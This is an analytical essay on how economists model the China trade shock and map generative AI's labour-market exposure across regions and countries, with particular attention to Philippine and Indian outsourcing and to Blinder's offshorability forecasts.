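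Models of the China shock differ most in how workers can respond. Lorenzo Caliendo, Maximiliano Dvorkin and Fernando Parro (2019) divided the United States into more than a thousand labour markets, each one an industry in a state. Workers can move to another state or industry, or leave work altogether, but moving is difficult. In their model, the China shock eliminates about 550,000 manufacturing jobs between 2000 and 2007. The country as a whole still gains, but the effects differ across labour markets.

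Simon Galle, Andrés Rodríguez-Clare and Moises Yi built a model in which workers can change industries but not commuting zones. Workers differ in what they are good at, so a skilled machinist may earn much less in a warehouse. The economists found that the average American gained, but the worst-hit groups lost up to four times that amount.

In Adão and colleagues' basic model, workers cannot leave their commuting zone and can only choose whether to work. This is stricter than reality, but the researchers found no evidence that population responded to the shock up to 2007. Their estimates imply that the China shock eliminated about 3 million American jobs between 1990 and 2007. After accounting for cheaper goods, the median real wage hardly changed, but real wages fell in a large fraction of commuting zones.

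Adão and colleagues describe the employment losses in their model as an order of magnitude larger than those in the other two. All three groups studied the same surge of imports, so most of this gap must come from how the models work.

When local demand for labour falls in the models with small losses, wages fall a little and nearly everyone keeps working. Adão and colleagues estimate that many people stop working instead. They also account for agglomeration, the tendency of firms to be more productive when there is more activity around them. If a furniture cluster loses half its factories, the specialist suppliers and repair shops may also close, which makes the remaining factories less competitive. The earlier models left this out, so an initial loss did not lead to further losses in this way.

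### Which models fit the regional evidence?

Economists can test these models against regional data. Autor and colleagues measured how income growth differed between American places, then compared those differences with the ones standard trade models generate. The models produced only a quarter as much variation. If the measured gap in income growth between a furniture town and an average town was 4%, a standard model would typically have shown a gap of about 1%.

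Autor and colleagues nevertheless accept the small national gain that such models predict. The models therefore seem to have predicted the national average better than they predicted who would lose.

Adão and colleagues draw the harsher conclusion that if a spatial model gets the differences between regions badly wrong, there is little reason to trust its national total, because the same parameters produce both. This is a strong argument against treating small predicted job losses as well established, but it doesn't show that 3 million is right. Different parameters could fit the regional differences and still imply another total.

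Their own estimate has two weaknesses. It relies on the same assumption about industry shocks as the 2021 follow-up to *The China Syndrome*, and, as they acknowledge, it would be unreliable if their model got the links between regions wrong. The evidence on those links is mixed. They found that job losses in one zone clearly hurt its neighbours, while Autor and colleagues, with data up to 2019, found only small and imprecise spillovers.

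Adão and colleagues estimated the strength of agglomeration, and how readily people stop working when wages fall, from the China shock itself, so a forecaster could not have had these estimates in advance. The commission's staff could have divided the United States into regions in 1999, but they would have had to guess both numbers, and the usual guesses would have produced regional losses that were much too small.

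## Mapping AI exposure across regions within a country

An exposure map needs only a score for each occupation's exposure to AI and counts of local jobs by occupation. A regional economic model of AI would need estimates of how workers and firms in each place will respond, which economists have had little time to measure. Researchers have published several exposure maps, and most of the ones for generative AI rank places in nearly the opposite order from maps made a few years earlier.

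### From occupation scores to a map

The basic calculation is a weighted average:

exposure of a place = Σ (occupation's share of local jobs × occupation's score)

Two invented cities have 100,000 workers each. The table gives every occupation one exposure score for robots and older software, and another for generative AI.

| Occupation | Automation score | Generative AI score | Share of jobs, office city | Share of jobs, factory city |
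|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software and finance staff | 20% | 60% | 40% | 10% |
| Clerks | 70% | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Factory workers | 80% | 10% | 10% | 40% |
| Care workers | 30% | 20% | 30% | 30% |

The office city's exposure to generative AI is 0.4 × 60 + 0.2 × 50 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.3 × 20, or 41%. The factory city's is 26%. With the automation scores, the order reverses, to 39% for the office city and 57% for the factory city.

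The two cities' exposure differs only because their mix of jobs differs, so an error in an occupation's AI score distorts the comparison most when that occupation is concentrated in a few places. If the correct score for software and finance staff were 20% instead of 60%, the cities' exposure would be 25% and 22%, and the gap would almost disappear. An equally large error in the clerks' score would leave the gap at 15 percentage points.

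Some maps show the share of workers whose occupation scores above a cut-off, instead of the average score. With a cut-off of 50%, the office city has 60% of its workers exposed and the factory city has 30%. If the clerks' score were 49%, those shares would fall to 40% and 10%, but the averages would barely change.

### The maps of 2018 and 2019

The OECD's *Job automation risks vary widely across different regions within countries* (2018) covered 21 countries. The share of jobs at high risk of automation ranged from 4% around Oslo to nearly 40% in West Slovakia. Spain had the widest gap between its most and least affected regions, at 12 percentage points, while Canada's was 1 point. Low-risk regions tended to be highly urban, with educated workers and many firms selling services to customers elsewhere.

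*Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (Muro, Maxim and Whiton, 2019), a Brookings Institution report, used McKinsey Global Institute scores for about 800 occupations to estimate the share of current tasks that machines could take over by 2030. The share reached 55% in small industrial cities such as Kokomo, Indiana, and Hickory, North Carolina. Among the 100 largest metropolitan areas, Toledo, Ohio, was near the top at 50%, and San Jose and Washington, D.C., were at the bottom at 40% and 39%.

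Risk varied more between metropolitan areas than between states. State averages ran only from 42.4% in New York to 48.7% in Indiana, while metropolitan averages ran from 39.1% to 56.0%. Comparing only states would therefore have made the risk look fairly even.

### How generative AI changed the order

The OECD's *Beyond automation* (2024) applied Eloundou and colleagues' scores to regions in 36 countries. It counted workers as exposed if generative AI could halve the time needed for at least 20% of their tasks, and as highly exposed if it could do so for at least 50%. On average, 32% of urban workers were exposed, compared with 21% elsewhere.

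Across regions, exposure to generative AI has a clear negative correlation with automation risk on the OECD's updated measure, which used expert ratings from late 2021. Greater London has the highest share of workers highly exposed to generative AI, 77%, but had the lowest share of jobs at high risk of automation, under 1%. La Guajira in Colombia had the highest automation risk, almost 29%, but is the least exposed region in Colombia to generative AI. A few places, including Sicily and Andalusia, are low on both measures.

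London's 77% is based partly on software that the people scoring the tasks expected but did not yet have. The OECD found that about 1% of workers across its member countries were highly exposed when it counted only the chatbots of the time, and almost 40% when it included the expected software.

In the United States, Brookings' *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts* put San Jose among the most exposed large metropolitan areas, at 43%, and Las Vegas among the least, at 31%. Toledo had moved to the low end of the range. The average urban county was at 35% and the average rural county at 30%, a gap too small to treat rural areas as safe.

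Brookings also leaves it unclear what the 43% measures. The text describes it as the share of San Jose's workers who could see at least half of their tasks change. But the method note describes multiplying each occupation's average score by local employment, which gives an average like the 41% for the invented office city. The ranking of cities may be similar either way, but the percentage can't reliably be converted into a number of workers.

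### The Iceberg Index

A third map contradicts the idea that big coastal cities come first. *The Iceberg Index* (Chopra, Bhattacharya and colleagues, 2025) catalogues more than 13,000 AI tools and matches them to the skills that 923 occupations require. It weights the results by wages, so it measures the share of work, by wage value, that AI tools could technically perform.

AI exposure in computing and technology jobs alone amounts to 2.2% of all wages, and is highest in Washington State (4.2%), Virginia (3.6%) and California (3.0%). When Chopra and colleagues include administrative, financial and professional work, the total rises to 11.7%, and South Dakota, North Carolina and Utah are more exposed than California. Tennessee, which has little technology work, is at 11.6%. Factories and warehouses also employ people to keep accounts, schedule deliveries and process orders.

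This conflicts with the other maps less than it seems to, because the index compares whole states. California's average includes both Mono County, where Brookings found exposure of 26.7%, and the county around San Jose, where it found 42.8%. South Dakota could rank above California even if San Jose ranked above every city in South Dakota.

Small errors could also change the state ranking. Chopra and colleagues give Ohio's index as 11.8% in one passage and 11.34% in another. That gap is about half the difference between Tennessee's index and Virginia's 12.48%, so state officials shouldn't give much weight to a change of a few places.

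### Planning with the wrong map

A federal official who used the 2019 map would have sent retraining money to Toledo and Hickory and treated San Jose as safe. The newer maps do not prove that decision wrong, because robots can still replace factory workers, the 2019 estimates ran to 2030, and the Iceberg Index leaves out physical automation.

Retraining factory workers for office professions is harder to defend now. In the 2019 estimates, machines could do 24% of the tasks in jobs that required a bachelor's degree and 55% in other jobs, so office work looked safer. Muro and colleagues warned that this might change as AI reached better-paid, non-routine work. Ten months later, the same three researchers treated AI separately in *What jobs are affected by AI* (Muro, Whiton and Maxim, 2019), where they observed that its effect on the labour market had been difficult to measure specifically.

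Clerical work was vulnerable on both the older and the newer scores, so a mayor worried about a local call centre would have seen the risk on either.

However, the mayor would have had to look at the town's occupations, because the town might not stand out on a map of average exposure. Suppose call-centre agents hold 15% of a town's jobs and have an AI exposure score of 60%, while everyone else does farm or care work with a score of 15%. The town's average exposure is about 22%, lower than that of either invented city, but it could still lose 15% of its jobs if its call centres closed.

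### Who could find other work?

Exposure is also a poor measure of hardship, because workers differ in how well they can cope with losing a job. Those with savings can spend longer looking for a new one. Older workers may find it harder to start again, and a city with many employers offers more chances than a town with one.

Suppose AI eliminates jobs equal to 5% of the exposed work in each invented city. The office city loses 2,050 jobs and the factory city loses 1,300. Suppose also that 80% of the displaced workers in the office city find similar work within a year, but only 40% do in the factory city. After that year, 410 people are still looking in the office city and 780 in the factory city, so the less exposed city needs more help.

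The China shock gives some reason to expect this pattern, since losses lasted in areas with few graduates while areas with many eventually recovered. But that shock hit factory workers, and if AI reduces demand for graduates in general, a city with many of them may not recover so easily. Combining savings, age and local vacancies into one measure of adaptive capacity also requires deciding how much weight to give each, and past shocks may be a poor guide.

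The OECD discusses a related measure meant to separate jobs that AI would assist from jobs it would replace. It uses features such as face-to-face contact, responsibility for decisions and the amount of training a job needs. Jobs that need more education appear better protected partly because training is itself part of the measure.

Losses may also be harder to handle if they are concentrated in one industry. Iowa and Virginia have similar Iceberg scores, 12.22% and 12.48%, but Virginia's exposure is mostly in finance and technology, while Iowa's is spread widely. Chopra and colleagues measure this concentration by squaring each industry's percentage share of a state's exposed wages and adding up the squares. Ten equal industries would score 1,000, and two would score 5,000. American states range only from 1,422 to 1,895, equivalent to about seven equal industries at the low end and slightly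 more than five at the high end. Few states therefore depend on one industry for most of their exposure, though individual towns may.

### When the employer is somewhere else

A map places workers where they live or work, but their employer may decide whether to adopt AI in another city. *Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* includes an adjustment for this:

effective adoption = (1 − R) × local adoption + R × average adoption among employers

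R is the share of an occupational group that works remotely, which is 55.9% for business and financial staff. For 2027, the model's adoption curves imply an adoption level of about 0.84 in the San Francisco Bay Area and an average of 0.59 for employers of financial staff across the five metropolitan areas studied. Effective adoption in the Bay Area is therefore 0.441 × 0.84 + 0.559 × 0.59, or about 0.70. This lowers the exposure of its financial occupations by 16.8%. In New York, where the model assumes slower adoption, exposure rises by 9.2%.

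The direction is plausible, but the adjustment is probably too large. The 55.9% includes people who work from home for only part of the week, and many of them must live near their office. The formula treats them as if their employer could be in any of the five areas. Only 27.9% of business and financial staff work entirely from home. Using that figure would halve the adjustment, to about 8% in the Bay Area and 5% in New York.

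The adoption curves are a bigger source of uncertainty. In the main version, 70.8% of the Bay Area occupations studied pass the model's moderate-risk threshold by 2027. The figure is 2.5% with slower adoption and 87.3% with faster adoption. The Bay Area stays ahead of New York in every version, but that lead is an assumption of the model.

### Checking the maps against local employment

Chopra and colleagues compared their exposure measure with use of Anthropic's Claude. They sorted states into three groups, once by usage and once by exposure, and 69% of states fell into the same group both times. But this test used their narrow index of technology jobs, so the agreement is little evidence for the 11.7% figure or South Dakota's high ranking. Heavy use of an AI model also does not show that people are losing jobs.

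The OECD compared regions' risk from the older kind of automation with their employment growth from 2011 to 2019. Regions with more high-risk jobs did not lose more jobs overall or create them more slowly. Total employment fell in 42 regions, and high-risk occupations accounted for most of the fall in only 11 of them. The test favored the risk scores, because they reflected what experts knew in 2021. A map drawn in 2011 would have been based on less information and could easily have been less accurate.

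Automation may still have put people out of work despite this result. In 70% of the regions where high-risk employment fell, other occupations added more jobs than were lost, but the OECD cautions that the people who lost work may not have been the ones who got the new jobs. The regions are also large, with each American state counting as one, so a town could have lost its main employer with little effect on the result.

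*Agentic AI and Occupational Displacement* reports a more direct test for AI, comparing exposure scores for 296 pairs of occupation and region with employment changes between May 2023 and May 2024. The rank correlation was −0.04, so the scores were almost useless for predicting which occupations would shrink in which places. The correlation was stronger for sales jobs, at −0.40, but they made up only 35 of the pairs.

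The researchers reasonably suggest that 2024 was too early for AI agents to have had much effect, but a score with no predictive value would have given the same result. They also point to the second quarter of 2025, when employment in finance, law and business support was 0.6% lower than a year earlier and healthcare employment was 3.6% higher. This is weak evidence about AI, because healthcare is the only low-exposure industry in the comparison and grows for reasons unrelated to AI. The researchers argue that interest rates cannot explain the regional pattern because rates affect all regions alike, but a city with many lenders and start-ups is more sensitive to them than most.

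They made a testable prediction that the correlation in the official data for May 2025 would be stronger than −0.15. Even a correlation of that size would be weak, explaining only a few per cent of the variation in ranks.

*The Urban-Rural Divide in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Tran, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) uses a better design, which relates each region's employment and wages separately to its automation exposure and its AI exposure, and lets both effects differ between rural and urban regions. It uses a shift-share instrument to deal with local shocks. In the results, a typical difference in automation exposure lowers the employment rate by about 3 percentage points in rural regions and 2 in urban ones, while AI exposure is associated with higher wages.

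Tran and colleagues describe the 120 regions behind these numbers as an "illustrative calibration" and name no country or survey that supplied the data, so the numbers are not evidence about any real place. A policymaker could use the design but should not quote the estimates.

In an International Monetary Fund study of American commuting zones from 2010 to 2021, Huang (2024) found that employment rates fell more in zones with greater exposure to AI. This is the best sign so far that a regional AI map can identify places that lose jobs, but the study period ended before the release of ChatGPT. The losses were concentrated in manufacturing, low-skill services and middle-skill occupations, which are mostly not the well-paid office jobs that put San Jose near the top of the newer maps.

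## Comparing AI's effects across countries

Comparisons between countries, like regional maps, can mislead when the employer deciding whether to adopt AI is somewhere else. Most international measures show poorer countries as less exposed to AI than rich ones because fewer of their people work in offices. But a country where most people work on farms or in shops can still have an export industry that consists almost entirely of exposed office work.

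### American scores in developing countries

In its *World Development Report 2016*, one of the first large comparisons, the World Bank applied Frey and Osborne's scores to the occupations of developing countries and concluded that about two-thirds of their jobs were susceptible to automation. This was higher than Frey and Osborne's figure of 47% for the United States because poorer countries had more manual jobs, especially on farms, and Frey and Osborne had scored many of these as easy to automate.

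The Bank did not expect machines to take those jobs soon, because machines save less money where wages are low and earlier technologies had reached poor countries late. It therefore published a second, lower set of estimates that allowed for these delays. Such delays may not apply to AI, though, because people can use chatbots on their phones.

In an older McKinsey estimate, existing technology could automate 48% of work activity in the Philippines, equivalent to 18.2 million jobs. Agriculture had the largest share, at 6 million jobs, so a Philippine official using the estimate to find the most vulnerable industry would have started with farms rather than call centres.

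### The ILO's index for generative AI

In 2025 the ILO and NASK, a Polish research institute, published an index that scores how far generative AI could automate each of nearly 30,000 work tasks. *Disruption without Dividend?* (Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler, 2026) explains that the tasks come from Poland's official classification of occupations instead of O\*NET, and that the scores combine a survey of 1,640 workers with expert review and AI modelling.

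The ILO then gives each occupation two numbers: the average score of its tasks, and the standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary across tasks. Suppose one job has ten tasks that all score 0.6, while another has six that score 0.9 and four that score 0.15. Both average 0.6, but AI can barely do four of the second job's tasks, so an employer is more likely to keep the worker and change the job. The ILO reserves its highest exposure category for occupations with a high average and little variation, which are mostly clerical.

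*Generative AI and Jobs: A Refined Global Index of Occupational Exposure* (Párraga Pérez, 2025) reports that about 25% of workers worldwide have some exposure to generative AI on its index, and 3.3% are in the highest category. The exposed share falls from 34% in high-income countries to 20% in lower-middle-income countries and 11% in low-income ones.

The latest figures for Southeast Asia come from the ILO's *Generative AI and labour markets in ASEAN* (2026), published in July:

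| | Share of workers exposed to generative AI |
|---|---|
| Singapore | 42.2% |
| Philippines | 28.1% |
| Indonesia | 21.7% |
| Viet Nam | 20.8% |
| Thailand | 20.6% |
| ASEAN | 22.9% |

Only 3.3% of ASEAN's workers, or 11.7 million people, are in the highest category. An April analysis by two ILO specialists gave similar results. The Global Filipino Magazine's *Philippines among ASEAN countries most affected by AI at work, report finds* summarises it as 21% to 28% of jobs exposed in the countries studied, with 3% to 4% at greater risk of replacement in the Philippines, Indonesia and Thailand. An earlier ILO brief put the Philippines at 27.2%, or 12.7 million workers, according to BusinessWorld's *PHL topped ASEAN in GenAI vulnerability* (2026). (That headline is wrong if ASEAN includes Singapore.)

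Exposure within the Philippines differs widely by occupation, sex and education, which the national figure does not show. In the April analysis, 93.7% of clerical jobs there were exposed, and more than a third were in the highest exposure category. BusinessWorld reports that this category contained 5.85% of working women and 2.15% of working men. It also contained 10.4% of workers with a tertiary education, but less than 1% of those with only a basic education.

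So far, the ILO has found no large-scale job losses from generative AI in ASEAN. Employment in highly exposed occupations has kept growing, though young workers' employment in some of them has grown more slowly or fallen. The OECD's older risk scores did not predict which countries' employment would grow more slowly, so the table is not a reliable ranking of future job losses.

### Adjusting for internet access and local tasks

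The basic ILO method gives an occupation the same score in every country. Gmyrek and colleagues tried two adjustments.

The researchers first accounted for internet access. In Mali, 12% of jobs are exposed to generative AI, but only about a tenth of the people who hold them are online, so 1.2% of Malian workers have both an exposed job and internet access. Across 49 countries, they counted 441.8 million jobs that AI would be more likely to assist than to replace. In 66.9 million of these, the worker had no internet access.

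Workers in jobs that AI is more likely to replace are more likely to be online. Among graduates in low-income countries, 13.2% have such a job, and 72% of those people are online. Gmyrek and colleagues conclude that poor countries may feel the disruption from AI sooner than the benefits. This is plausible, but much of their data covers internet access at home, and workers' own internet access isn't enough for an employer to automate an office.

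The second adjustment accounted for the tasks people do at work. Surveys in 46 countries show that workers in poorer countries do less non-routine analytical work, such as solving unfamiliar problems, than people in similarly exposed occupations in rich countries. When the researchers recalculated exposure using these task differences, Ghana, Laos and Sri Lanka fell in the ranking, while Japan and Singapore rose. They conclude that standard scores exaggerate exposure in poor countries.

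Cucio and Hennig (2025) reach the opposite conclusion in *Artificial Intelligence and the Philippine Labor Market*, a study published by the International Monetary Fund (IMF). They reason that their estimates for the Philippines are conservative because some jobs in developing countries involve more routine work, which is easier to automate. Both papers cite the same research by Julieta Caunedo and colleagues on how tasks vary between countries. Each may be right about a different technology, because ordinary software can take over routine work, while generative AI can also help with analysis.

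Neither adjustment makes much sense for an agent in Manila who answers questions from an Ohio bank's customers. The agent handles the same calls as an American agent would, even if other Filipino clerks do different work, and is online all day, so the unadjusted score is probably the better guide for that job.

### Jobs that AI may assist, and countries' preparedness

In January 2024 the IMF estimated that AI would affect about 40% of jobs worldwide and 60% in advanced economies, as Metrobank Wealth Insights' *IMF* reports. It put the figure at 40% for emerging markets and 26% for low-income countries, according to The Star's *IMF sees 36% of Philippine jobs eased or displaced by AI* (2024). The IMF concluded that poorer countries faced fewer immediate disruptions but might fall behind because they lacked the infrastructure and skills to benefit from AI.

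These percentages are much higher than the ILO's partly because of the IMF's threshold for high exposure. In the method Cucio and Hennig describe, an occupation is highly exposed if its score is above the median, so about half of all occupations qualify however capable AI is. The resulting percentage is the share of people who work in the more exposed half of occupations, and it doesn't measure how much of their work AI could do.

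The method then divides the exposed jobs by complementarity, meaning how likely AI is to help the worker rather than replace them. The complementarity score combines six features of a job: communication, responsibility, physical conditions, the consequences of mistakes, routine and required skills. Teachers and lawyers score high on both exposure and complementarity. Customer service representatives and accountants are also highly exposed, but score low on complementarity.

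Cucio and Hennig applied the scores to the Philippine labour force survey of October 2022, which distinguishes 436 occupations. To compare the Philippines with its neighbours, they repeated the calculation using ILO data with only 43 occupational groups:

| Share of workers | Exposed, AI likely to assist | Exposed, AI likely to replace | Less exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philippines, detailed data | 22% | 14% | 64% |
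| Philippines, broad groups | 10% | 27% | 63% |
| Other emerging Asian economies, broad groups | 9% | 18% | 73% |
| Advanced Asian economies, broad groups | 24% | 26% | 50% |

The estimated share of Filipinos in jobs that AI is likely to replace nearly doubles, to 27%, when the same jobs are sorted into broad groups instead of detailed ones. The detailed figure is the better estimate for the Philippines alone, but comparing it with the neighbouring countries' 18%, which is based on broad groups, would make the Philippines look safer than its neighbours. Workers in the Philippines are at greater risk when broad groups are used for both.

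Even the detailed figure is a poor measure of AI's likely effect on outsourcing. Cucio and Hennig found that BPO had the highest proportion of jobs that AI was likely to replace, and 73% of workers in the industry category they used were contact-centre clerks. But BPO employed only about 3% of Filipino workers. Even if AI was likely to replace every BPO job, those workers would make up only about a fifth of the 14%.

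Business process outsourcing (BPO) matters more to the Philippine economy than its share of jobs suggests. Its revenue equalled 7.4% of GDP in 2023, although this overstates its contribution to GDP because revenue includes the cost of what firms buy from other businesses. The industry is concentrated in contact centres, which accounted for 83% of revenue and 89% of employment in the country's IT and business process management (IT-BPM) sector in 2024, according to AMRO, an economic research organisation for Southeast Asia, China, Japan and South Korea.

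The IMF also has a preparedness index, which is the simple average of scores for digital infrastructure, human capital, innovation and regulation. The Philippines scores about the same as other emerging economies, with better human capital but weaker infrastructure. BusinessWorld reports that it ranked 56th of 188 countries in the 2024 Government AI Readiness Index.

A high preparedness score isn't necessarily good for workers, because firms in a well-prepared country can use AI to replace people sooner as well as to make them more productive. Cucio and Hennig point out that the IMF's index also doesn't account for the importance of business process outsourcing to the Philippines. North America buys about 70% of the industry's services, so how soon AI reaches those jobs depends more on how prepared American firms are than on how prepared the Philippines is.

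### The Global Automation Atlas

Garg, Crosta and Baier (2026), in *Global Automation Atlas*, tried to include local conditions from the start. They used a Google AI model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, to score 18,797 O\*NET tasks in each of 124 countries from 0 to 3, based on how much of each task current technology could take over at a reasonable cost. Tasks that score 2 or above count as exposed. The atlas covers robots and ordinary software as well as AI.

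The share of exposed tasks ranges from 3.3% in South Sudan to 61.6% in China. In low-income countries, 43.2% of the tasks are exposed under American conditions but not under local ones. According to the model's ratings, for example, software has largely taken over securities trading in Australia, but Burundi lacks the electronic markets this requires.

The country-specific scores seem informative. In 11 of 12 countries, they predicted the sophistication of firms' technology better than fixed industry scores did, and adding them to other measures improved predictions of firms' AI use in 19 of 23 European countries. However, when the researchers had a second AI model classify a sample of the tasks as exposed or not, its answers matched the first model's only 75.1% of the time. Small differences between countries are therefore unreliable, and both models could also make the same mistakes about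 poor countries.

Local conditions are the wrong measure of AI exposure for exported work. If a trader in Burundi placed orders for an Australian firm on Australian markets, the firm could replace the trader with software it already used in Australia, but the atlas would still classify the task as unexposed in Burundi.

### How the methods rank the Philippines and India

The methods give different results on which of the two largest outsourcing countries is more exposed. Some figures are averages for a group of countries, so they allow only a rough comparison. The preparedness scores are older ones from the consultancy Deloitte, reported in *Automation looms large on PH agri jobs*.

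| Measure | Philippines | India |
|---|---|---|
| ILO index, workers exposed | 28.1% | about 20% (lower-middle-income average) |
| IMF method, workers highly exposed | 37% | 27% (average for emerging Asia) |
| Global Automation Atlas, tasks exposed | 32% (average of six lower-middle-income countries in East Asia and the Pacific) | 38% (average of five lower-middle-income countries in South Asia) |
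| Deloitte, preparedness for automation | 56% | 44% |

The Philippines appears more exposed than India in the ILO and IMF figures, but India may be more exposed according to Automation Atlas. The atlas' *India*, which uses an earlier release of the data, puts India above the South Asian median.

Farming probably explains much of the disagreement. About 45% of Indian workers are in agriculture, compared with about 20% in the Philippines. If no farmers and 35% of other workers were exposed in both countries, the exposed share of all workers would be 19% in India (0.55 × 35%) and 28% in the Philippines (0.80 × 35%). Indian office workers would be no safer than Filipino ones, but India would look safer because a larger share of its workers farm. The atlas's share of exposed tasks doesn't depend on how many people do each task, so a large farm workforce does not lower it.

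A single national figure is a poor guide to outsourcing in India or the Philippines. Hiru News reports that outsourcing employs nearly 6 million people in India and generates about 7% of GDP, compared with nearly 2 million workers and more than 8% of GDP in the Philippines. India's outsourcing workers are only about 1% of its workforce, so the industry could collapse with almost no effect on the country's average exposure.

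The methods agree much more about occupations than about country rankings. The atlas gives customer service representatives in India a score of 2.55 out of 3, and billing clerks 2.68. The ILO puts many clerical jobs in its highest category, and the IMF classes customer service as work that AI is likely to replace. For an outsourcing country, these scores are more useful than its place in a world ranking, and they would be most useful combined with a count of the jobs that serve foreign clients.

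### Models in which countries grow apart

Exposure indices describe the jobs countries have now. IMF economists have also modeled how AI could change countries' incomes through wages, investment and trade.

In *Will the AI Revolution Cause a Great Divergence?* (2020), Cristian Alonso and colleagues modelled one advanced and one developing economy. They treated AI as "robots", a kind of capital that can do workers' jobs, and assumed that the two countries differed only in their overall productivity. The gap between them grows in three ways when robots improve:

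- Wages are higher in the advanced economy, so its firms already use more robots and gain more from the improvement.
- Robots raise the return on investment there, which draws capital out of the developing economy. Its GDP falls for a time.
- If robots replace only unskilled workers, the goods and services that depend on unskilled labour become cheaper. A developing country that exports them earns less for the same amount of work, possibly permanently.

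The third mechanism matters most for outsourcing, because it can make a country poorer even if nobody loses a job. If competition from AI cuts the price of an hour of customer service from $12 to $9, a country that sells the same number of hours earns a quarter less from them, a loss that an index of exposed jobs can't show.

Eugenio Cerutti and colleagues built a more detailed model in *The Global Impact of AI* (2025). It accounts for three differences between economies: how much of their work is in industries exposed to AI, how prepared they are for it, and whether they have access to the data and technology it requires. They estimate that AI could add more than twice as much to growth in advanced economies as in low-income countries. Better preparedness and access would narrow the gap but probably not close it.

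In this model, a country gains from AI mainly by using it at home, so high exposure can be an advantage. That makes sense for a bank in Singapore that uses AI to process loans faster, but less so for a call centre whose foreign client could install the AI instead. The two papers also address different questions, so Cerutti and colleagues' result could be right for low-income countries as a group without showing whether the Philippines, a middle-income country with an unusual export industry, would gain or lose.

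### Who decides and who gains

The World Bank gave two reasons to expect slow automation in poor countries: low wages and slow adoption. Only the point about wages applies to exported services, because the client is in a rich country and can adopt AI as soon as its own systems allow, regardless of the supplier's electricity or internet.

Low wages still offer some protection. Cucio and Hennig cite an estimate that moving work abroad cuts costs by 20% to 40%. If a team costs $100 an hour in Ohio, the same work would cost $60 to $80 in Manila. An AI system that costs $90 an hour could replace the Ohio team but would be more expensive than the Manila one. At $20, it would be cheaper than both. This protection lasts only as long as AI remains fairly expensive, and AI prices have been falling quickly.

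The benefits may also go to a different country from the losses. Suppose the Ohio bank pays a Manila call centre $15 million a year. It then buys an American company's AI system for $4 million a year and keeps a small team in Manila for $3 million. The bank saves $8 million a year, the AI company receives $4 million, and the Philippines loses $12 million in export revenue. The Philippine government cannot tax the bank's savings to help the people who lost their jobs, whereas the American government could have taxed the bank and the AI company if the call centre had been in Ohio.

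The Philippines would keep more of the money if the Manila provider installed the AI itself. Suppose the provider paid the same $4 million for the system and charged the bank $10 million for the whole service. The bank would save $5 million, and $6 million would stay in the Philippines instead of $3 million. The provider might also win new clients at the lower price. But the bank could get quotes from competitors, including the AI company, so the provider might not be able to charge $10 million for long.

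Some evidence suggests that clients abroad can cut this kind of work quickly. Gmyrek and colleagues cite a study by Betai and Chen of a large online marketplace where firms, mostly in rich countries, hire freelancers, mostly in developing ones. After ChatGPT's release, the number of outsourced service positions fell by an average of 39%, and the value of contracts by 48%. A freelance job is much easier to end than a contract for a thousand call-centre agents, so these figures are a poor guide to how fast BPO might shrink.

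## Past forecasts for offshore services, checked against employment

Economists, international agencies and trade associations have made forecasts about offshore services for about 20 years, and some of the dates they forecast for have passed. The best-known early forecasts were about job losses in the United States, the main client country. Later ones were about the Philippines and India, where the work was going.

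### Blinder's list of jobs that could move abroad

In 2006 the Princeton economist Alan Blinder guessed that 42 to 56 million American jobs, 30 to 40% of the total, might be vulnerable to offshoring. The guess was crude because it treated nearly all the jobs in an industry as equally easy to move. *How Many U.S. Jobs Might Be Offshorable?* (Blinder, 2007) replaced it with an estimate based on scoring each occupation separately.

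Blinder first asked whether the worker had to be at a particular place in the United States. If so, the job could not move; a taxi driver's job is an example. If not, he asked whether the worker had to be near the rest of the work unit. A data-entry clerk does not, so that job was "highly offshorable". A factory worker does, but the whole factory could move, so most factory jobs were "offshorable". Blinder and a research assistant then used O\*NET's job descriptions to place each occupation on a scale from 0 to 100. Computer programmers scored 100, telemarketers 95 and bookkeeping clerks 84. The scale only ranks occupations, so a score of 95 does not mean a 95% chance of moving.

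Blinder estimated that 22% to 29% of American jobs in 2004 (29 to 38 million), depending on the cutoff he used, were offshorable or would become so within a decade or two. He stressed that this was not a forecast and that firms would move only a fraction of these jobs.

He also admitted that someone who scores jobs by judgement may unconsciously produce the result they expect. As a check, he hired a human resources professional to score the same occupations independently. They agreed on whether an occupation could move offshore at all in 587 of 799 cases, or 73%, although Blinder describes it as roughly 80%. Chance alone would have produced about 52% agreement. The total has better support than the individual scores, because Blinder and Krueger (2009), in *Alternative Measures of Offshorability*, used a household survey and also found that about 25% of US jobs were offshorable.

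Customer service was especially hard to score because some representatives answer telephones and others travel to meet clients. Blinder split the occupation into four equal parts and put one in each of his categories, from the easiest to move offshore to the hardest. His index therefore has no single score for customer service, the occupation that matters most to Manila.

### What happened to those jobs

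Ozimek (2019), in *Overboard on Offshore Fears*, matched Blinder's scores to Census Bureau data on 414 occupations and found no relationship with job growth over the following decade. According to a New York Times account of the results, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The white collar job apocalypse did not happen* (2019), 15 of 26 highly offshorable occupations had grown and 11 had shrunk, for a net loss of fewer than 200,000 jobs. The next group, rated "offshorable", had gained more than 1.5 million.

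Blinder did not predict how many jobs would leave, but he suggested that highly offshorable occupations might grow more slowly than in the government's projections for 2004 to 2014, which had almost no correlation with his scores. Ozimek's results do not support that suggestion.

The scores were much better at predicting who would work from home. The share of Americans working from home rose from 3.3% in 2000 to 5.2% in 2017, and over the last decade of that period it rose most in the occupations with the highest scores. Blinder had correctly identified work that people could do at a distance, but his critics and supporters had mostly assumed that it would move to other countries.

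Ozimek was chief economist at Upwork, which earns money when firms hire remote freelancers, so his conclusion suited his employer. That is a weak reason to reject it, because other researchers can repeat the comparison with the same scores and Census data. A more serious problem is that an occupation can grow even while some of its work moves abroad, if demand rises quickly enough. American employment data alone can't show how much faster the occupation would have grown if that work had stayed.

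Employment in the supplier countries suggests that a good deal of work did go abroad. *The Big PH IT-BPM Leap*, a 2022 plan from the IT and Business Process Association of the Philippines (IBPAP), includes estimates by the consultancy Everest Group that 1.7 to 2.2 million people worldwide worked in offshore and nearshore services in 2005, and 7.3 to 7.8 million in 2020. The industry therefore added at least 5 million jobs while most of the American occupations that Blinder considered easiest to move were growing.

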